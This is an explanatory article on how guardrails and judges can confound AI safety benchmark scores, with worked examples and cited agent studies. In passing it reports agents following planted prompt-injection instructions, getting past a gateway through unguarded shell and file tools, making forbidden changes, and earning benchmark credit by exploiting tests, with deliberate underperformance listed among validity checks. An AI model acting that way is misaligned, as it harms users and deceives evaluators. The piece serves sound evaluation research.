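# Safety benchmarks in which one component decides both the outcome and the score

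## How a guardrail or judge can take the place of the system being measured

A safety benchmark measures how often an AI system does something harmful, using a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the results. The system is usually a language model or an agent (a language model that can call tools such as an email client or a database). Developers often add a guardrail to an agent, which is software that checks each action and can block it before it takes effect. Evaluators often use software to score the results too, and this judge is sometimes a second language model. Either the guardrail or the judge can determine the result more or less alone. When that happens, a reckless model and a careful one get the same score, and the score published for the model describes the guardrail or the judge instead.

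### The policy, the gate and the scorer

Suppose an assistant reads a company's inbox and answers the mail. In some test messages, outsiders ask for customers' bank details, and the benchmark counts the tasks in which those details leave the company. The *policy* is the model that writes the replies. (The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is whatever picks an action in a given situation. Here, a written list of permissions is called a rule set.) The *gate* is a filter on outgoing mail that blocks any reply containing an account number. The *scorer* turns the finished run into a result. It can be a program, a classifier, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or a clerk who checks the sent mail against a list of the real account numbers.

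The *proposal* is what the policy tries to send, and the *outcome* is what reaches the outsider after the gate has acted. Without a gate, the two are the same.

In a hypothetical example, a careless policy tries to leak bank details in 40 tasks out of 100, and a careful one tries in 4. The filter recognises account numbers written in digits but misses those spelled out in words. The careless policy spells them out in 10 of its 40 attempts, and the careful policy does so in 1 of its 4.

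### Four arrangements

Whether these two policies look different on paper depends on how the evaluator connects the gate and the scorer.

| Arrangement | Leaks counted, careless policy | Leaks counted, careful policy | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No gate, separate scorer | 40 | 4 | The policy, as far as the scorer is accurate |
| 2. Gate, separate scorer | 10 | 1 | The policy and the gate together |
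| 3. One component as gate and scorer | 0 | 0 | The component's agreement with itself |
| 4. Scorer also picks the answer, from eight drafts | under 0.1 | about 0 | The policy, the number of drafts and the scorer together |

Without a guardrail, the scorer finds every violation the agent attempts. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran part of an experiment this way on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline and shop customers under a written rule set. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the rules do not allow the agent to cancel, and the agent cancels it anyway. The benchmark's own scorer compares the final database with the correct one, finds a difference and fails the run. Forbidden changes of this kind occurred in 11.1% of the runs without guardrails, a figure that reflects how those agents behaved on those tasks.

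With the filter on, the clerk counts 10 leaks for one policy and 1 for the other. The policies still rank in the same order, but the gap between them has shrunk from 36 tasks to 9. If the filter had no blind spot, the gap would be zero (the next section gives the formula). The clerk's count would still be correct, because no bank details would have left the company under either policy.

A separate scorer can still expose a bad gate. Im tested gates of three strengths, of which only the strongest could stop a change outright, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. The records suggest that the gates rejected valid requests because their evidence summary had lost the order status and the customer's authentication, which may explain the result. A scorer based on the gates' own verdicts would have counted those rejections as violations caught.

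Using one component for both jobs hides the leaks that the component misses. Suppose the evaluator is short of time and, instead of paying the clerk, runs the filter again over the sent mail and counts the hits. The count is zero because the filter has already held back everything it can recognise, even though the folder contains ten replies with account numbers written in words. It would be zero even for a policy that tried to leak in every task. If the filter is a language model that sometimes changes its verdict on the same message, there will be a few hits, but they measure its inconsistency. An evaluator who counted the filter's *blocks* would get 30 and 3, which gives some information about the policies but none about the leaks in words.

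The overlap can also be partial. In Im's experiment, the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked the evidence at the gate and served as a judge of the finished transcripts, with different instructions for each task. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of the runs, and that judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on how much of the transcript it received. If it had been the only scorer, the forbidden changes it passed would have been counted as successes. These results don't prove that the gate and the judge erred on the same cases.

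In the last arrangement, called best-of-n selection, the policy writes several drafts, the scorer rates them, and the evaluator submits the top-rated draft and reports its rating as the result. If the careless policy writes eight drafts per task and each has an independent 40% chance of leaking, all eight will leak in about 0.07% of tasks (0.4⁸). A scorer that recognises leaks will therefore nearly always find a clean draft, and the careless policy will look almost as safe as the careful one.

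### Confounding

A score is *confounded* when it varies with something other than the thing it is credited to. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) shows how much a safety score can vary with the guardrail. The study compared five rule sets of different strictness across 225 runs, matched by trace, injected fault and random seed. The mean safety score was 0.000 under the three laxest rule sets, 0.597 under the next and 0.681 under the strictest. Task success fell as the rules tightened, from 0.356 to 0.133 to 0.067. These changes are the finding in a study of guardrails, but if a league table listed 0.681 beside a model's name, readers would credit the model with the effect of the rule set.

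Epidemiologists use "confounding" more narrowly. Vineis, in *History of bias*, explains that confounding is a mixing of causal effects that arises when risk factors are unevenly spread through the study population, and that it is distinct from bias. By that standard, a comparison of one vendor's model behind a strict filter with another's behind a lax filter would be confounded, while a filter that also assigns the scores would make the measurement biased. The plain sense of "confounding" covers both cases. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, concludes from the software-engineering literature on the subject that a score that changes with the measuring equipment, and not with the quality it is supposed to capture, measures something else and should not be treated as even a rough estimate of that quality.

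### Two meanings of "oracle"

In software testing, an oracle is a rule that decides pass or fail. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work. The *test oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. The survey compares any practical oracle, D, with an ideal one, G, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. D is *sound* if G accepts everything D accepts, and *complete* if D accepts everything G accepts. In general, no test oracle is both sound and complete.

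The mail filter is unsound in this sense because it accepts account numbers written out in words. If it serves as both gate and scorer, every message that D accepts and G would reject passes both checks, and nothing else in the setup can reveal the error.

"Oracle" can mean the component that judges answers, but evaluators also use it for a policy that is given the right answers, so that they have an upper limit to compare other systems with. Examples include an assistant with a list of the requests it should refuse and a script that replays the reference solution.

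*Oracle-policy parity* occurs when the policy under test and a reference policy given the right answers get the same headline score because a shared component determines the result. When the mail filter does the scoring, for example, a policy that knows which requests to refuse scores zero leaks, and so do the careful policy and the careless one. Equal scores alone don't establish oracle-policy parity, since a very good policy can match the reference policy through its own performance.

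Chen found something similar in a real evaluation using τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The benchmark's scoring function determines the correct final state by resetting the database and running the reference solution in it, but it never restores the agent's version. Chen's own test software scored each run after the session had ended, so it read the state left by the reference solution and, in effect, compared that state with itself. The database check passed 4,194 of 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, 2,883 passed, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

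This case is close to the pattern but does not fully match it, because there was no gate and the agents did not tie exactly. The benchmark's own software reads the verdict without checking the database again, and its published scores are not in question. Chen calls the fault an integration failure for which both sides share the blame.

Oracle-policy parity is not an established term. The literature covers the underlying fault under older names, two of which come from fields outside computing.

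### Criterion contamination

Personnel psychologists validate a hiring test by checking its scores against a *criterion*, typically some measure of how well people later do the job. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists four ways a criterion can go wrong, adapted from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor. One is *criterion contamination*, in which extraneous elements get into the criterion. In the text's example, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making. The rating may now reflect the test score as much as the decisions, and the test will seem to predict performance well.

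Factors other than the test score can also contaminate a criterion. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, found that supervisors' liking for their subordinates was very strongly associated with the ratings they gave, independent of the employees' ability. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, employers should keep scores on a selection procedure out of any judgment of employees that will serve as a criterion. The equivalent for a benchmark would be to keep the gate's verdicts from the scorer.

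According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), it was becoming clear by the mid-twentieth century that psychologists had taken much greater care over their tests than over the criteria used to validate them. Chen makes nearly the same complaint about agent benchmarks, arguing that nobody tests the scoring function because people treat it as the definition of success.

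### Incorporation bias

In medicine, a study of a diagnostic test compares the *index test* being studied with a *reference standard*, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2003), in *The development of QUADAS*, a checklist for judging such studies, warn of *incorporation bias* when the result of the index test helps to establish the final diagnosis. For example, if a study of MRI scans for multiple sclerosis bases its reference diagnosis on clinical follow-up, spinal fluid and MRI, the scan is partly being compared with itself. If the doctors knew the scan result but it wasn't part of the reference standard, the checklist treats that as a separate fault, *review bias*. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, group the two together, which seems more useful for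 benchmarks, because reading "blocked by filter" in the log can bias a judge even if the filter has no formal role in the scoring.

According to Kohn and colleagues, incorporation makes both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the test catches) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears) look higher than they are. In their example, a study of a blood test for acute heart failure, two cardiologists set the reference diagnosis from each patient's chart without seeing the blood result. But the chart included the chest X-ray, and the study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight. The reference diagnosis was independent of the blood test but not of the X-ray, so it makes little sense to call a scorer "independent" without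 saying what it is independent of.

This fault is not rare in at least some areas of medicine. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood marker for infection in newborns and found that 10 had made the rival test, used for comparison, part of the reference standard. More data does not fix the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a meta-analysis that ran into it, concludes that no statistical adjustment can restore the missing independence. An independent reference can still be inaccurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* gives the example of a dental CT scan read blind, which is independent of the ordinary X-ray under study but finds only 89% to 91% of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

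The analogy between diagnostic tests and benchmarks is limited because a diagnostic test doesn't change the patient's disease, whereas a gate changes the outcome it reports. Incorporation bias therefore only makes a diagnostic test look better than it is. When the mail filter also keeps the score, the same bias makes the filter look flawless, and its control over the outcome also makes the careless policy indistinguishable from the careful one.

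## Why good and bad policies end up with the same number

A harmful act enters a benchmark's score only if three things happen. The policy has to propose it, the gate has to let it through, and the scorer has to recognise it afterwards. The measured harm rate *h* is the product of the three probabilities:

h = p × m × s

Here *p* is the share of cases in which the policy proposes harm, *m* is the gate's miss rate (the share of those proposals it lets through), and *s* is the chance that the scorer recognises harm that got past the gate. With the clerk as scorer, the careless policy in the inbox example has *h* = 0.40 × 0.25 × 1 = 10%.

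Suppose a reckless policy proposes harm in 60% of cases and a careful one in 10%, and both sit behind a gate that misses 2% of harmful proposals. With a perfect scorer, the reckless policy scores 1.2% and the careful one 0.2%. The reckless policy's score is still six times as high, because the gate and scorer scale both rates by the same factors. But the difference shrinks from 50 percentage points to one, so a benchmark needs many more cases to detect it.

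### What the formula assumes

For a single policy, the formula is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly if we ignore false alarms and if m and s are the values for that policy's own harmful proposals. Using it to compare two policies requires stronger assumptions.

One assumption is that the gate misses the same share of both policies' proposals. *AID-Guard* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The study put an authorization gate in front of two models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in material an agent reads while doing ordinary tasks. It counted a dangerous proposal when the model issued the attacker's call, and an unsafe effect only when the call also ran and met AgentDojo's test for a successful attack. The gate rejected 30 of 36 dangerous calls from a DeepSeek model and 11 of 17 from a Qwen model, so the miss rate m was about 0.17 for the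 first and 0.35 for the second. These counts are too small to establish a real difference. If it were real, a policy that proposed harm in 10% of cases could rank as less safe than one that proposed it in 20%, because the first would score 3.5% at the higher miss rate and the second 3.3% at the lower one.

The formula also uses the same p with and without the gate, but a refusal can lead an agent into a different attack. This happened in five task-and-attack pairs in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026).

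False alarms can make up a large part of the score when a gate has removed most of the real harm. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a gate compiled from written rules. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, AgentDojo reported a 10.5% attack success rate on its Slack tasks even with the gate on. All eleven attempts counted as successes were the same attack, which tries to make the agent invite an outsider to the workspace, add them to a channel and then remove them. The gate blocked all three calls every time, so the outsider never got in, but AgentDojo scores this attack by the calls the agent issues, whether or not they run. The other agent model, gemma-4-26B, never issued all three calls, so it triggered no such false alarms.

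If the scorer raises a false alarm in a fraction *f* of the cases without a harmful outcome, the measured rate becomes pms + (1 − pm)f. A false-alarm rate of 1% would raise the 1.2% and 0.2% above to about 2.2% and 1.2%, so the reckless policy would look less than twice as bad as the other.

### How many cases it takes to tell two policies apart

Evaluators usually plan for 80% *power*, which means that if the difference is real, a test at the 5% significance level will detect it four times out of five. The standard approximation for the number of cases per policy is

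n = 7.85 × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

where 7.85 is the constant for that power and a two-sided test. It reproduces a figure given by Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*: 4,670 prompts per model to tell a 1% harm rate from 0.5%. The table applies it to the reckless and the careful policy, with a perfect scorer.

| Gate's miss rate | Reckless policy scores | Careful policy scores | Cases needed per policy |
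|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 60% | 10% | about 10 |
| 25% | 15% | 2.5% | about 76 |
| 10% | 6% | 1% | about 210 |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | about 1,090 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.01% | about 22,000 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

An exact test would need somewhat more cases in every row, and the approximation is crude for the ten-case row. Still, once the rates are small, halving the miss rate roughly doubles the number of cases needed, so a benchmark of fixed size reveals less about the policy as the gate improves.

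For comparison, AdvBench and HarmBench, which Kaur identifies as the two most widely cited sets of adversarial prompts, contain 520 and 400 prompts. The largest of the eight suites in Kaur's audit contains 2,100. AdvBench and HarmBench are too small for the 2% row, and all eight suites are far too small for the 0.1% row.

These figures also assume independent cases, but benchmark prompts often come in families written from one template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (c − 1)ρ to get the effective number, where *c* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the number of cases needed rises from 1,090 to about 2,070.

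### When the gate is also the scorer

The probability s applies only to harm that the gate has let through. If the gate also does the scoring, as the mail filter did, then s = 0, provided that it checks the same content against the same threshold and always gives the same result. The reckless policy then scores 0.6 × 0.02 × 0 = 0% and the careful one 0.1 × 0.02 × 0 = 0%, although 12 in every 1,000 cases under the reckless policy end in harm.

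A larger sample doesn't help. It arguably makes matters worse, since 10,000 clean cases look like very strong evidence.

Kaur proposes measuring the evidence in a clean result by dividing the chance that one kind of model would produce it by the chance that the other kind would. For the two policies here, ten clean cases without a gate favour "careful" over "reckless" by about 3,300 to 1. Behind the 2% gate, 200 clean cases favour it by only 7.5 to 1. When the gate is also the scorer, both policies produce a clean result every time, so the ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence either way.

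A perfect gate (m = 0) gives the same zero, even with a separate and accurate scorer. An evaluator can't tell from the headline number whether m or s is responsible, and has to look at how the scores were produced.

The result is also not guaranteed to be zero if the gate and the scorer are the same language model but see different material, or if the model's verdicts vary between readings. If two readings of the same message were fully independent, s would be 1 − m, or 0.98 in the example, and the second reading would catch nearly everything the first one missed. There is little reason to expect independence, because whatever made the model overlook a message the first time is still in the message. Using a different model doesn't guarantee a high s either, since both models can miss the same kinds of messages.

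### What zero harmful outcomes in 200 cases shows

If a run of n independent cases contains no recorded harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 1.49% for 200 cases. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives this bound for the false alarms of an AI-text detector. The usual shortcut is the *rule of three*, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) states as −log(0.05)/n. This is roughly 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 cases.

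The bound means that if the true rate were above 1.49%, a clean run of 200 cases would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1.49%. The bound also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of cases in advance. An evaluator who decides when to stop based on the results so far needs a different method. Medical researchers have long warned against reading zero events as zero risk, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper with the seminal discussion.

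For a gated benchmark, the bound applies to h, so the evaluator has to divide it by m × s to get a bound on p. With a 2% miss rate and a perfect scorer, 1.49% divided by 0.02 is about 74%, so a clean run of 200 cases behind this gate is compatible with a policy that proposes harm in nearly three-quarters of them. Showing that p is below 10% would take about 1,500 clean cases behind the gate, compared with 29 without it. If s = 0, the division is impossible and the run puts no limit on p.

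Two clean runs are even easier to misread. The reckless policy, with a true harm rate of 1.2%, will record no harm in 200 cases about 9% of the time, and the careful one, with a rate of 0.2%, about 67% of the time. A more typical result would be two harmful outcomes for the reckless policy and none for the careful one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives that difference a p-value of about 0.5. If the careful policy has no harmful outcomes, the reckless one needs at least six for the difference to be significant, which at its true rate happens in fewer than one run in twenty.

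It is then accurate to report "no significant difference between the models", but many readers will take this to mean that the models are equally safe. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one.

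They recommend *equivalence testing* instead. The researcher decides beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. They do if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the chosen range.

On a gated benchmark, the range of differences treated as negligible has to shrink in proportion to the rates. Suppose the evaluator considers a difference of up to five points between two policies' proposals negligible. With the 2% gate, that becomes a difference of 0.1 points in their scores. Even if neither policy produced any recorded harm, ruling out a difference that large would take about 3,000 cases per policy. An evaluator who kept the five-point range for the gated scores would find the reckless and careful policies equivalent with a moderate sample, even though their proposals differ by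 50 points.

### Fifteen models at zero

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, preprint, July 2026) includes a table with this pattern. The paper describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. Before a tool call takes effect, the gateway uses a cryptographic signature on each message to verify which user is behind the request, then checks the call against rules that the agent cannot read or change.

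Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a red-teaming study of agents in a live environment. Each scenario offered the model dangerous tools that the person asking had no right to use. Kodathala ran each scenario once at each of five settings of *temperature* (the amount of randomness in a model's output), and a model failed the scenario if it issued the dangerous call in any of the five runs. Qwen3 Max completed only four scenarios because its provider limited the number of requests.

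| Scenarios with a dangerous call | Models | Attack success, no gateway | Attack success, with gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | Fable 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 8 | MiniMax M3, MiMo V2.5 Pro, GLM 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 5 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 of 8 | GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 38% | 0% |
| 4 of 8 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 of 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62% | 0% |
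| 3 of 4 | Qwen3 Max | 75% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column come from the rule engine's decisions. Kodathala ran the production code with the caller registered as a non-owner. Every scenario required a tool that the rules reserve for owners, so the engine denied every dangerous call. This fixed m at 0 in the formula, so h would have been 0% even for a model that attempted all eight attacks.

Kodathala acknowledges that it is "immediate" that a rule set denies a tool it forbids. He sees the value of the result in the outcome being deterministic and the same for every model, so that the wide differences between models don't affect whether a forbidden tool runs. The experiment supports this claim about the gateway. Not every guardrail would do as well. A content classifier flagged only four of the same eight prompts, because the attacks read like ordinary requests. The gateway took at most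 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

Another of Kodathala's experiments is a stronger test of the gateway, because the gateway could have failed it. The experiment applied three sets of rules to nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*. The full gateway blocked all nine. A version that checked the arguments of each call but not the user's identity blocked four, and a version with delegation tokens but no rules about arguments blocked none. Kodathala reimplemented the two simpler designs, so the result doesn't rank the products they imitate, but it shows what the identity check adds.

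None of this shows which model is safest. Comparing the models requires the results without the gateway, which Kodathala prints beside the results with it. Even those support only rough comparisons. Each scenario is scored by the worst of five runs, which, as Kodathala notes, measures susceptibility and not the share of runs in which a model misbehaves. A model that issued the dangerous call in 13% of its runs on every scenario would be expected to fail about half the scenarios. There are also only eight scenarios, so a difference between two failures and five could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3). Fable 5 had no failures, but the upper bound on its failure rate is 31%, even if one treats the eight scenarios as a random sample of attacks, which they are not.

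The ranking matters because the gateway covers only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in file, shell and web tools left on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Kodathala treats closing this route as the operator's job. If an operator leaves it open, m is 1 and the harm rate depends on the model again. Kodathala's conclusion that a cheap model behind the gateway gives "uniform tool-layer safety" therefore holds only for calls that go through the gateway and that the rules forbid.

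Yu and colleagues report a similar tie between two models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without their gate, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of runs with gemma-4-26B and 44.1% with Llama-3.3-70B. With the gate, both rates fell to 0%, although the models still issued the attacker's call in 42.4% and 40.7% of runs, respectively. The gate therefore produced both zeros, and the two models were about equally susceptible to the attacks.

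The two zeros nevertheless hide a difference. Sometimes the agent followed the planted instruction to make a payment but sent the money to someone the user had paid before. The gate allowed these payments because the rules permit paying known payees, and the benchmark didn't count them because the attack had not reached its goal. This happened in 2.8% of the gated runs with gemma and 7.9% of those with Llama, which sent $41,250 in total. If the definition of harm includes such payments, the benchmark's s for this kind of harm is zero.

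### When the policy is too careful to test the gate

The product is also zero when p is zero, and then the benchmark can't show how much the gate helps. Kodathala had this problem on the AgentDojo banking tasks, with 20 combinations of user task and attack per condition. No attack succeeded against either model, Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash, even without a defence, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent.

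The gateway's rules allowed payments only to known payees, so it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. This reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models. With attacks present, Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate fell from 60% to 40%, while Fable 5 completed no tasks with or without the gateway. Kodathala reports the gateway as a net loss of utility on this test.

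Zero successes in 20 attempts leaves an upper bound of 14% on the success rate, so the test doesn't show that these models are immune. The gateway also blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, including two password changes. It is hard to say how much harm those blocks prevented, because the undefended runs produced no successful attack. A call that serves the attacker doesn't always achieve the attacker's goal. In Yu and colleagues' undefended runs with gemma, the agent issued such a call in 142 cases and the attack succeeded in 134.

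Testers can supply harmful proposals to a gate directly instead of waiting for a policy to misbehave. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting the attacker's tool call into the run after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker had taken full control of the model. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, 18 attacks succeeded despite the gate. Some attacks would have failed even without the gate, because the inserted call ran before the agent had the data the call needed. Dividing 18 by 609 therefore understates the gate's miss rate, since the 609 include those attacks.

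## Deciding whether the score is about the model, the guardrail or the whole system

*Bounded Agents* fed an attacker's calls straight into a gate, which measures the gate but not the model's policy. The result is useful to someone buying a gate, but not to someone choosing a model. Evaluators therefore have to decide first which claim the score should support, because the set-up, the denominator and the treatment of blocked answers depend on that claim.

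### Three claims

A safety score can support a claim about the policy, about the gate or about the deployed system as a whole.

| | Policy | Gate | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The policy proposes little harm | The gate catches harmful proposals and spares harmless ones | The deployed whole causes little harm |
| Keep fixed | Tasks, tools, instructions, budget and scorer, with the gate off or only recording | The set of proposals | Model version, gate, permissions and every route to the tools |
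| Vary | The policy | The gate | Users, tasks and attacks |
| Divide by | All cases that gave the policy a chance to do harm | Harmful proposals (miss rate) and harmless proposals (false-block rate) | All requests in a sample that resembles real use, including blocked ones |
| Refuting result | Frequent harmful proposals, even if none takes effect | Harmful proposals that get through, or harmless ones that don't | Frequent harmful outcomes by any route, including routes that skip the gate |

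For the careless policy in the inbox example, the rate of harmful proposals is 40 in 100, the gate's miss rate is 10 in 40, and the system's harm rate is 10 in 100. Reporting that last figure as the gate's miss rate makes the gate look better than it is, and the error is larger when the policy is more careful. With the careful policy, the same gate would seem to miss only 1%, although it still misses a quarter of the leaks that reach it.

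The gate's score needs the second denominator because a filter that blocked all outgoing mail would never miss a leak. Good results for the policy and the gate don't establish the claim about the system, because the agent may be able to reach its tools without going through the gate.

Even the claim about the policy is about a model within some system. The capability scores that developers publish for a model correspond roughly to the best system anyone could build on it, according to the forum post *AI as systems not just models*. A rate of harmful proposals likewise applies to the model with the prompts and tools that the evaluator used. For claims about the whole system, *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a post from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, adds that the tests must represent the product's purpose and reflect how real users interact with it.

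### What OpenAI asks evaluators to state

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is the company's guidance for outside evaluators, who test its models. It sorts claims differently and ties each kind to a *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around the model. Evaluators should use the strongest credible harness to support a claim about what a model can do. To compare systems, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. To support a claim about safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could carry out.

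The claim about safeguards covers only half of the claim about the gate, because the evidence OpenAI wants for it does not include harmless requests that the safeguards block. The claim about the policy, which concerns *propensity*, or what a model tends to do, is missing. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate propensity. An evaluator who wants to rank models by how much harm they propose can use the rules for a controlled comparison, but OpenAI doesn't endorse that use.

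OpenAI wants every report to state the claim, describe the tasks, and specify the tested system, including its reasoning setting, tools and safeguards. Reports should also give the budget, the methods used to draw out the behaviour, and the checks on validity. Those checks cover shortcuts that earn credit without the intended behaviour, leaked test answers, broken tasks, deliberate underperformance and refusals. Reports should explain whether refusals were included in the results and how many samples they compromised.

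Such checks can change a result greatly. In an evaluation cited by OpenAI, METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from exploiting the test.

### Harm the gate passed and harm that happened

A guardrail can fail to intervene without harm following, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the two events separately in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They placed six guardrails around a simulated household robot and used five kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to get a model past its safety training) to disguise 300 unsafe instructions. Their *bypass rate* is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. Their *hazard success rate* is the share that end in simulated harm, such as a fire. They also gave the robot 300 safe instructions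 and measured how many the guardrail wrongly stopped and how many tasks the robot completed.

The two rates for unsafe episodes can differ widely. With GPT-4o planning the robot's actions, the guardrail AgentSpec had a bypass rate of 80% and a hazard success rate of 36%. This is partly because a robot that accepts a harmful instruction doesn't always manage to carry it out. Even with no guardrail, only 48% of the unsafe episodes ended in harm.

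RoboGuard's rates were 82% and 24%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low 24% rate to replanning, in which the guardrail returns a bad plan to the planner for rewriting. This explanation seems inconsistent with their definition of a bypass, since returning a plan is an intervention.

The bypass rate is also defined slightly differently from the miss rate *m* in the previous section. Its denominator is all unsafe episodes, including those in which the planner refused or wrote a harmless plan. If a guardrail inspects plans and correctly allows a harmless one, the episode would still count as a bypass.

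RoboSafe, the guardrail with the best defence, looks worse once its results on safe instructions are included. It cut the hazard success rate with GPT-4o to 5.75%, but it also stopped 91% of the safe instructions, and task completion fell from 65% to 11%.

### The objection that only the whole system matters

Users interact with the model and its guardrails together, and a model's proposal harms nobody if a guardrail blocks it. If every model scores the same behind a guardrail, that seems to be good news for the buyer, who can choose the cheapest one.

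*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 AI Snake Oil essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about safety from the model alone, because safety depends largely on the context in which people deploy it. *APort Vault* (2026), a vendor's benchmark of payment authorization for agents, adds that the answer to "which model is safer" goes out of date when the developer retrains the model, and doesn't tell a deployer how much risk remains after choosing the best one. The deployer needs to know what happens when the same model faces the same attack with and without enforcement.

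This is a good argument for measuring the system, but a measurement of the system is not a measurement of the model. The equality described above may also not hold with a different gate. Wang and colleagues' averages over the five attacks show how easily it can disappear.

| Guardrail | Hazard success, GPT-4o | Hazard success, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.74% | 41.91% |
| RoboGuard | 23.85% | 23.70% |
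| RoboSafe | 5.75% | 15.07% |

Without a guardrail, DeepSeek-V3.2 does somewhat less harm than GPT-4o, but behind RoboSafe it does more than twice as much harm as GPT-4o. The order also reverses in each of the three template-based attacks, so it doesn't depend on the attack that refines its prompts against each planner. A buyer who saw only the RoboGuard results would call the two planners equally safe.

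The equality also holds only for the routes the gate covers. If a company gives its model a tool outside Kodathala's gateway, for example, any differences between models that the gateway's uniform 0% masked will reappear.

The equality also doesn't extend beyond the cases and attacks in the test. OpenAI warns that a safeguard test with simple prompts supports only a narrow claim if real attackers can build their own tools. A difference too small for the benchmark to detect may also matter once the system is in use. With the previous section's gate, which has a 0.1% miss rate, a million attempted attacks would lead to about 600 harmful outcomes for the reckless policy and 100 for the careful one.

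Retraining a model makes its score out of date, but a system's score also goes out of date whenever the model or the gate changes. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgment. This position seems more defensible, and it requires measuring the model and the surrounding system separately.

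It doesn't matter whether the model or the guardrail prevented the harm if the buyer is choosing between finished products, can't remove or bypass the guardrail, tests on cases that resemble real use, counts the harmless work that the guardrail blocks, and repeats the test after each update.

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, come close to this situation. They gave 12 models pairs of office requests, with the company's records forbidding the action in one version and permitting it in the other. Providers' safety filters ended 10 of the 13,500 runs. Zhao and Lin counted each block as the deployer would experience it, as a safe stop if the records forbade the action and as unfinished work if they permitted it. All 10 blocks fell on forbidden requests. Removing them changed no model's safety score by more than about 0.001 and did not change the ranking.

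### How the counting rule decides the matter

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 harmful prompts. The model refuses 30, the provider's filter blocks 50, and the remaining 20 get a harmful answer. The safety score depends on how the evaluator counts the 50 blocked prompts.

| Counting rule | Safety score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| A block counts as a refusal | 80 of 100 = 80% | The model and the filter together |
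| Blocked prompts drop out | 30 of 50 = 60% | The model, on prompts that the filter didn't stop |
| Only the model's own refusals count | 30 of 100 = 30% | The model alone, if the filter reads its answers |

Suppose a second model has no filter, refuses 65 prompts and answers 35. It would look worse than the first model if blocks count as refusals, and better under either of the other rules.

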